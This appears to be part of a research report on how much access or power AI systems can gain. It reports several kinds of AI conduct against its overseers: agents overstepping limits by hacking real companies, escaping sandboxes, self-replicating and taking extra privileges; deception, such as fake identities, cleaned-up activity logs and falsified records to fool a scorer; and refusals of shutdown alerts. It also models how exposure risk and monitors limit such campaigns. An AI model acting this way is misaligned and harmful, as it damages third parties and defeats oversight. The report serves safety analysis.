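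Fading beliefs are a serious obstacle to winning elections by chatbot but a minor one to obtaining a password, because how long a belief has to last depends on the action. A change of mind about a candidate has to last until polling day, and the follow-ups suggest that most of it will not if the election is more than a month away. Some beliefs last longer, and Caffier and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% for two months. When someone is asked for a permission, the belief has to last only until they click "approve". The permission then stands until somebody withdraws it, even if the person who gave it has had doubts since.

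### An attempt to win access

None of these experiments tested whether a model could talk someone into giving it access. The closest evidence comes from an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge run 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. The agents were supposed to work on a simulated network, but in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%.

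In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test. It needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The agent created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to agree, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

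The agent never gained the access it sought. Agents did gain the use of some online accounts for a short time, but not by persuading anyone to hand them over. One run left the accounts behind with instructions, and later runs found and reused them. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and ended every run within an hour of the alert. They later worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left there. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

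If the maintainer had approved the code, the position gained would have been partly granted and partly taken. The maintainer would have knowingly accepted a change to the project, but nobody would have agreed to what the code did on other people's computers. This kind of position lasts only until someone reads the code closely.

The 21% rate does not apply to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse, and the instructions did not forbid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible within the rules, although agents went out of scope in some correctly configured runs too. We can't infer much from one refusal about how reliable such persuasion is. Even ten independent refusals would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 26%. AISI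 writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### What the replays found

In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of why the model had acted as it did. The researchers replayed the attempt in a simulation with no internet connection. In the original run, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

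After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when the researchers let it continue with the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 additions. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. This matters for granted position too, because a manager who widens a system's permissions after it says it would never deceive a colleague may have learned very little about what it will do halfway through a difficult task.

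The researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios to measure how common the behaviour was. The table gives the share of samples in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it did not try.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
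| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These rates measure how often the models tried, and a test with a simulated maintainer cannot show whether a real one would have given in. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops at practical obstacles may carry on once it is skilled enough to get past them.

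Anthropic's newer models look much better than Mythos 5 here. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that they also began the attack far less often in Anthropic's own replays. But they were much quicker to suspect a test of their behaviour than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because it stated in 89% of samples that its tools' responses were fabricated.

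### Can many attempts make up for a low success rate?

A system can write to thousands of people at little cost, so a low success rate might not hold it back. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and failure carries no penalty, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%. For some purposes one success is enough, such as when an attacker needs a way into any one of 300 companies.

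Repetition also gives people more chances to notice. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that it exposes the system and ends the whole campaign. With probability 1 − p − d neither happens, and the system can try again. The chance that it succeeds within n attempts is then

p / (p + d) × [1 − (1 − p − d)ⁿ]

However many attempts the system makes, this never exceeds p / (p + d). The table shows the results when p is 1%.

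| Chance of exposure per attempt | Success within 10 attempts | Success within 100 attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 61% | 91% |
| 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 5% | 8% | 17% | 17% |

The risk of exposure makes little difference over ten attempts but a great deal over a hundred. If each attempt carries a 5% chance of exposure, the campaign lasts about 17 attempts on average, and planning for more than about 50 adds almost nothing to the chance of success. The overall chance of success in a long campaign is limited by the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of exposure on each attempt, so a system gains as much from halving the chance of exposure as from doubling the chance of success. The style of argument that worked best in the political experiments would be a poor choice here, because it includes many false claims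 that a suspicious reader could check.

At AISI, one exposure nearly ended everything. A single alert stopped all the runs, including those that had done nothing wrong, and AISI then reviewed about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. One organisation controlled every copy of the agent and could switch them all off. A system running on computers that no single organisation controls would be in a stronger position. If its target exposed one false identity, it could switch to another, as Mythos 5 considered doing. Suppose that 5% of attempts lead to exposure but only one exposure in 50 ends the campaign. The effective value of d is then 0.1%, and the chance of success within 100 attempts rises from 17% to 61%. How much a system can gain by persistence therefore depends heavily on whether the people it approaches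 report it and whether anyone connects the reports.

The formula also treats every attempt the same. A maintainer who has refused once will be warier the next time and may warn others, which lowers p and raises d. A system that learns from its failures raises p and lowers d. No published experiment has measured either effect for requests for access.

Organisations can lower the chance that an attempt succeeds by requiring a second approval. If two people decide independently and each has a 1% chance of giving in, an attempt succeeds one time in 10,000. With a 5% chance of exposure per attempt, the system's chance of succeeding before it is exposed falls from 17% to 0.2%. The protection disappears if the second person signs whatever the first has signed, because the system then has only one person to persuade.

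## How much position can an AI system gain by hacking?

Hacking can give an AI system a lot of access within days, but no system is known to have kept much of it for long. In the largest incident so far, agents gained administrator control over parts of another company's systems within a day of getting in, and lost it less than two days later.

Hacking is the most direct way to turn capability into position because nobody has to agree to it. A customer has to want what a system sells, and a maintainer has to approve its code, but anyone who can exploit a flaw in a computer's defences can get in. Access to one computer can also lead to others, since computers store passwords and keys for the machines they work with. If every machine held keys to two new ones, an intruder could go from one machine to more than 1,000 in ten steps. Security teams try to prevent this by giving each machine only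 the keys it needs, so how far an intruder gets depends heavily on how well they have done this.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit flaws in software. In July 2026, OpenAI ran it on tens of thousands of agents at once, in environments with no direct internet connection. According to OpenAI's technical report on what followed, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for another way to get a passing mark. They found that they could leave each other messages in an internal service that supplied software packages, and they got past its restrictions to reach the internet.

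Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

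The table shows what the agents gained at OpenAI and elsewhere, and how long they held it.

| Position | Gained | Lost | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator control of OpenAI's package service | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days |
| A cloud customer's computer, which served as a base | 9 July | 13 July | 4 days |
| Parts of Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | 13 July | About 2½ days |
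| A key that gave administrator control of the package service again | 13 July | 20 July | 7 days |
| Administrator control of a group of OpenAI machines | 19 July | 20 July | Less than a day |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process customers' datasets and took full control of at least one server. They also gained administrator-level access to one cluster, a group of machines that a company manages together, and started their own program in another. They collected credentials for the company's databases, private network and messaging platform, and copied four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, they went from a single worker to high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They ignored most of what they could reach. According to the Hugging Face summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier,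 2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* counts 17,613 recorded actions, about 2.7 a minute over four and a half days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day, with 7,677 on 11 July alone. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. These failures mattered little because the agents could try another action within seconds and needed only a few successes to move forward.

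The companies give different dates because they start counting from different events. Hugging Face's record begins on 9 July, but its first two days cover the agents' work on the outside computer they used as a base. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's own systems to 11–13 July, which is the better measure of how long the agents held those systems.

### What did the agents want?

Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how an automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that this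 was at most a secondary aim.

OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. They took over part of a company for information they didn't need. Bostrom and Carlsmith argue that even a system with a modest aim can have a reason to acquire resources. This case fits their argument and shows that the reason can be mistaken. It also means that a system's aims are a poor guide to how much position it will try to take, since passing a test would not ordinarily seem to require access to another company's servers.

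### How the agents lost their access

AI-assisted monitoring first flagged the intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company shut the agents out on Monday 13 July, after they had spread through its systems over the weekend. It revoked their credentials and rebuilt the servers they had compromised. Some agents noticed that their keys had stopped working, and one reported this on the message board.

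By then the attack was already much weaker. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think it more likely that an unexpected outside process killed them than that they ran out of budget. We can therefore infer little from the two and a half days about how quickly Hugging Face could have expelled the agents at full strength.

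It took another week to find out who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI then asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this request to 16 July, but OpenAI's report dates it to 17 July. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to discover agents attacking its own infrastructure. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in the investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

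OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the package service, OpenAI discovered that they controlled it. It took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, which removed their position but not their capability. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet. OpenAI had also trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the message board, so the model may have learned from that access before it was removed.

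After 13 July the agents still had a way back into OpenAI's package service because they had left a stolen key and the tools for using it in storage that anyone on the internal network could read. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found the key and tools and restored administrator control. They then read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account. Much of this happened after the first alert, which came about five and a half hours before OpenAI began stopping the runs. OpenAI eventually removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and shut down the last known version of the research model on 29 July.

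Hugging Face could make stolen credentials worthless by changing them, but an intruder with a copy of its code can still study it for weaknesses after losing access to the original.

### Incidents at other companies

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four cases in which Claude models entered real systems during hacking exercises. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

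| Model | What it gained or did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a similar name to the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
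| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The agents in these runs worked alone, so a break-in does not require hundreds of agents. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could pass discoveries on to others that had time left, and Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent would probably not have reached by itself.

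It is hard to say how common such break-ins are. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs. Anthropic's figure covers many models and includes any run that might have had internet access, whereas every AISI run had it. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of all kinds and found no further case of similar severity.

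Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Models from more than one developer can therefore break into real systems.

### Would this happen in ordinary use?

The conditions of these tests made break-ins much more likely. To measure the models' full ability, developers had told them to hack something and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. The models could also reach the internet, though for different reasons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that OpenAI's agents broke through the restrictions, Anthropic's models were connected by mistake, and AISI's were connected by design.

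Ordinary safeguards seem to greatly reduce hacking by AI systems. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the software and instructions that normally accompany Codex, its coding agent, cut the rate at which a model compromised systems outside its task by more than 99% compared with the research setup. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, and that the automatic checks in its coding product would have blocked two. Both companies ran these tests on behaviour they already knew about, so the results probably overstate how well the safeguards work. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which checks a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated and the monitor accepted this.

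A hundredfold reduction can still leave many break-ins when a model is widely used. Suppose that without safeguards, 1% of agents would attack an outside system, and that safeguards cut this to 0.01%. A million comparable tasks would still produce 100 attacks. Most everyday tasks neither involve hacking nor give the agent an impossible problem, so the true number should be far lower.

The incidents are much better evidence of the agents' skill. Hugging Face's servers were real, its staff were defending them, and the agents got in without first seeing the company's private code. A criminal group, a government or anyone else who runs an equally skilled model without safeguards could expect to gain similar access.

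### Is hacking skill growing?

In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) cites AISI tests in which recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step attacks. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

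The events at OpenAI may overstate how quickly AI systems are getting better at hacking, because they involved several models and later agents could build on what earlier ones had written down. An agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service on 8 May. Agents succeeded on 26 May, controlled the service a month later and were inside another company by 11 July. ExploitGym scores are also an imperfect measure of skill. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended method, yet models have at some point produced correct answers to 78% of all the tasks. Either the estimate is too high or some of those answers came from shortcuts.

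If models have improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them, companies can largely protect themselves by fixing known flaws quickly. That would have helped on 19 July, when agents at OpenAI extended their control through a flaw that was already public. Defenders can also use the models to look for flaws before attackers find them, as OpenAI did in its own systems after the incident. When a break-in comes to light, the owner usually closes the way in, which makes the next one harder. OpenAI reported the flaws in the package service to the company that makes it, which could then protect its other customers.

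The same models can help attackers more than defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The attackers did not face this obstacle because OpenAI had switched off their safeguards. AI companies can fairly easily remove this disadvantage by approving defenders in advance, and OpenAI has since given Hugging Face special access.

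### Gaining access and keeping it

The amount of position a system holds depends on how often it gains access to organisations and how long it keeps that access. If it breaks into *a* organisations per week and keeps access to each for an average of *T* weeks, it will hold about *a* × *T* of them at any time, so doubling either *a* or *T* doubles the number it holds. A system that breaks into one organisation a week and keeps access for two and a half days, as at Hugging Face, holds about a third of an organisation on average. If it kept access for 30 weeks, it would hold 30.

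As with persuasion, every hacking attempt can attract attention. If each action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the intruder, an intruder that took 17,600 actions would have an 83% chance of being exposed. After one exposure, the owner can cut off many of the intruder's points of access at once by changing every credential it might have seen. An intruder that acted less often would go undetected for longer, but it would have fewer chances to find a way further in.

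The security company Sophos argues that AI systems will find it harder to stay hidden than to break in, because there is no public collection of stealth techniques to learn from and training on coding tasks does not reward avoiding detection. The second reason looks doubtful after the OpenAI incident. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% had falsified some entries. These were small experiments aimed at fooling the automated scorer, with little sign of attempts to deceive people. Still, a model that learns to hide cheating from a grader may also be learning something that helps it hide from a security team. Sophos itself describes an attacker who used a dozen AI agents to look for ways past security software and worked through more than 70 techniques in days.

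Going unnoticed is also not enough to keep access. Anthropic's earliest incident took place in January and nobody found it until August, but the agent did not keep its access all that time, because its run ended after a day or so. To benefit for longer, a system has to keep running or leave behind something that a later run can use. OpenAI's agents left the key they had stolen in shared storage, and it still worked six days later.

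## How much more can a system do once it has more compute, data and tools?

An unchanged model can do much more when it gets more computing power, information or tools. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that with a small budget of run-time compute, the best models could complete cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 20 times as much compute, they could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 14 hours. How much a system gains depends mainly on whether it can tell right answers from wrong ones. It usually loses the gain when it loses access to the extra resources, unless a developer uses them to train a better model.

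### What extra run-time compute buys

Models read and write text in tokens, chunks averaging about three-quarters of an English word, and every token takes computing power. A system with a lot of computing power can therefore reason for longer, which lets it try an approach, notice a mistake and go back. It can also start afresh many times and keep the best attempt, or run many copies of itself that divide up the work and share what they find.

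In AISI's tests, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens made the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time about seven times as long, so each doubling of the budget lengthened them by a little over half on average. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model could finish a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours unless AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

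In another study of simulated attacks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Performance rose with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase added about the same amount, so equal gains required increasingly large additions of compute.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The table shows how much the average score rose when they extended the budget beyond what published tests usually allow.

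| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
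| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are unsurprising, since their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench is the real exception, because the models hardly improved with 625 times as many tokens. A model can't test medical advice by rereading it the way it can test a program by running it. The grading method may also have hidden some improvement.

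Extra copies of an AI system can finish a job sooner, but they help only with the parts that can happen at the same time. If 1% of a job has to happen in sequence, 10,000 copies will finish it about 99 times as fast as one copy, and a million copies will finish it about 100 times as fast.

### Repeated attempts need a checker

Suppose a system has a 2% chance of solving a problem each time it tries. If it makes 100 independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). But the system also has to recognise the right answer. If it picks one of the answers at random, its chance of being right is still 2%.

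Most real checkers are somewhere in between. The table assumes that the checker accepts every right answer and that the system stops at the first accepted answer, or after 100 tries.

| Share of wrong answers the checker accepts | System ends with a right answer | System ends with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87% | 0% |
| 1% | 64% | 31% |
| 10% | 17% | 83% |
| 100% (no checking) | 2% | 98% |

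Wrong answers outnumber right ones by 49 to one here, so even a checker that catches 90% of the wrong ones lets through more wrong answers than right ones. A system without a checker can instead choose its most common answer, which works if its mistakes vary but fails if it keeps making the same one.

The 87% also depends on the tries being independent. Suppose the model has a 20% chance per try on one problem in ten and no chance on the other nine. Its average success rate is still 2% per try, but 100 tries will solve only about 10% of the problems, even with a perfect checker. If every try exactly repeats the first, 100 tries will solve no more problems than one.

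The experiments by McFadyen and colleagues show both problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers raised the success rate by 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they did not. Even the smaller figure is generous, because it counts a question as solved if any submitted answer was right. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

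About 92% of the failed runs on Humanity's Last Exam also ended because the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row, despite having information that the answer was wrong. Splitting the same total budget across ten separate runs raised the share of questions with at least one right answer from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the average gain was less than three percentage points, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. That comparison used only 12 problems, but the result makes sense if long proofs need long attempts.

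### Two results and what they cost

In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Even if the outside force on a fluid is smooth and the fluid starts at rest, its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. The question was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*).

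OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company used compute to find a proof. OpenAI gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, with some trying to prove that the equations always behave well and others trying to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in around 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other Millennium problems to this one, gave them the solution to the related problem and passed the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

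The 10,000 agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, or roughly 13 million each. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI used a stronger internal model, so its actual costs may have been quite different. If every agent had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have worked for about 100 years in total.

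It is hard to tell how much the number of agents contributed, because OpenAI switched to a further trained version of the model partway through and has not reported what a smaller group would have achieved. The result shows what a very capable model can do with a very large budget, but not how much each contributed.

Anthropic's attack on HAWK was much cheaper. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped manage the project. The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, it cuts the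 expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

One agent had rejected the central idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it, which is a good reason to run more than one agent. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack extends well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics. One would expect extra compute to help produce this kind of result, since a longer search can find a new combination of known methods. The code breaks a weakened version of HAWK in a few hours, so anyone can check that the attack works.

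Anthropic had no such test for its other main result, an improved attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The attack would take far too much computation to run. Mythos found it in a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. A system gains less from extra compute than its output suggests if it produces results faster than people can check them.

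The AES work is also an example of correlated failure. In the first runs, Claude kept giving up because it treated the existing attacks as impossible to improve on, and a hundred more runs would probably have ended the same way. The researcher changed this with a single message explaining that models tend to treat the task as impossible.

### Private data and better tools

Extra reasoning cannot replace missing facts. A system that has to guess a random six-digit code has a one-in-a-million chance per try, and a lock that allows only three tries rules out brute force. If the system can read the file that contains the code, it needs only one try. Likewise, reasoning cannot substitute for access to a company's sales records or a laboratory's unpublished results.

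A system can also use private information to judge where its effort is likely to succeed. OpenAI began its work on the Millennium problems after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of them. The rumour turned out to be about the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic. They had solved a related problem about fluids. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster asked whether private material from Codex had contributed to OpenAI's result.

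OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Any such improvement would have come through training and would last. Even if no private data reached the model, the rumour was valuable because it helped persuade OpenAI to spend millions of dollars' worth of compute on these problems.

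Tools let a system act on its answers and check them. A model with a code interpreter can run a simulation instead of estimating the result, and the proof checker Lean can reject a faulty proof without a mathematician reading it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares models with only basic supporting software to agents with the best available. In late 2024, the better software raised the average success rate on a set of programming tasks by almost 40%. The gap later narrowed, perhaps because newer models needed less help or because the tasks had become too easy to show a difference.

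### Can extra access make a system worse off?

In theory, extra access cannot hurt a system that can simply ignore it. Let A be the set of actions open to the system, B the actions that new access adds, and V(a) the value of action a for whatever the system is trying to achieve. Then

max V(a) over A and B together ≥ max V(a) over A alone

because the best action in A is still available. This holds for any aim, but it requires that the old actions keep their value and that the new ones cost nothing to hold. It also concerns only the best outcome the system could reach, and a system may choose badly.

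The simplest exception is a resource that costs money to hold. Suppose a system's best plan earns $100, and a database subscription would raise that to $120. If the subscription costs $30 whether or not the system uses it, the best possible profit falls to $90. A system that can cancel the subscription in advance avoids the loss.

Giving an agent new powers can make its existing actions less useful, because other people react to those powers. An agent that can give discounts attracts customers who try to talk it into one, as happened at the *Wall Street Journal*'s kiosk. Without that power, it could have refused truthfully and kept the goods. Administrator rights may bring closer monitoring, which slows even ordinary work. An agent that holds passwords can also be tricked out of them, as Cass was.

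A system with more options can also choose badly among them. Reading a million documents uses up tokens that could have gone into solving the problem, and a misleading document may set the system on the wrong approach. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have done better to submit the correct answers they already had.

### From money to usable compute

A person with a bank account can buy compute fairly easily. In mid-October, renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, cost $2.74 an hour in completed rentals and $3.53 in advertised ones, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Running one all month would cost roughly $2,000 to $2,600. Supply is not the main obstacle either, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus.

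An AI system that rents chips also has to pass identity checks, pay the provider, install a model and keep it running without anyone shutting it down. The files that make up Claude or GPT-6 Astra sit on computers that their developers control, so an agent running on one of these models would have to steal those files to copy itself to a rented chip. It can instead buy more use of the same model, but the developer can see and stop this.

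Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested these steps in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, giving four agents 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. AISI's RepliBench tests similar skills, such as passing a financial company's identity checks and buying compute from a cloud provider. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%, according to AISI. They were best at getting money and compute, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

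A system that succeeds at 60% of separate tasks would complete the whole process much less often. If it has to complete four steps in a row and each works 60% of the time, it will succeed in about 13% of attempts. At 90% per step, it will succeed in about 66%. AISI also warns that the tests are simplified and that a real attempt would have to go unnoticed.

Models have since become much better at copying themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports on 2026 tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. The success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% in a year. In one run, Qwen 3.6, a small open-weight model, spread from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country. Each move took about 50 minutes.

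Qwen 3.6 has 27 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. At two bytes each, they take up 54 gigabytes, which fits on a single H100 chip. A copy on a rented H100 would have to earn at least $2,000 a month to support itself. Every agent in Andon Labs' December trial lost money. A copy on someone else's machine would have no rent to cover, but it would last only until the owner found it. Most office computers also can't run even a model of this size at a useful speed.

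### Do models take extra access when they can?

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven models a simulated Linux computer to look after. The models didn't need extra privileges to finish their tasks, but had opportunities to take them. For example, a model setting up remote access for others could add its own key to get back in later. Each model did a series of ten tasks ten times under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

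An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 tasks, and people confirmed it in 40, or 1.4% of the total. This category included resisting shutdown and hiding actions as well as taking resources or permissions. Corrected for the judge's errors, rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of Gemini's behaviour looked like confusion, since it often started on later tasks before anyone had assigned them. Threatening models with termination for poor results did not raise the overall rate.

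The true rate could be higher. People checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had passed, and Azarm and colleagues told the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator commands where this was standard practice. But the judge flagged every run in a separate test where a model was instructed to seek power, so it was unlikely to miss anything blatant.

The SysAdmin models behaved very differently from the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. Those agents were much newer, and many were stuck on tasks they could not solve. The SysAdmin models had at most 25 turns per task and could manage with the access they had. Even so, power-seeking was about nine times as common in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns as in tasks that took five or fewer. Models seem to take extra access mainly when they can't make progress with what they have, so a test with only easy tasks will make them look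 more restrained than they are.

The models were less cooperative when someone tried to stop them. Azarm and colleagues sent a security alert that included the correct code and told the model to abandon its task. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of the alerts, usually because it thought they were a trick. Operators who want to withdraw access should therefore change the permissions rather than rely on the model to comply.

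### Does the gain belong to the system or its situation?

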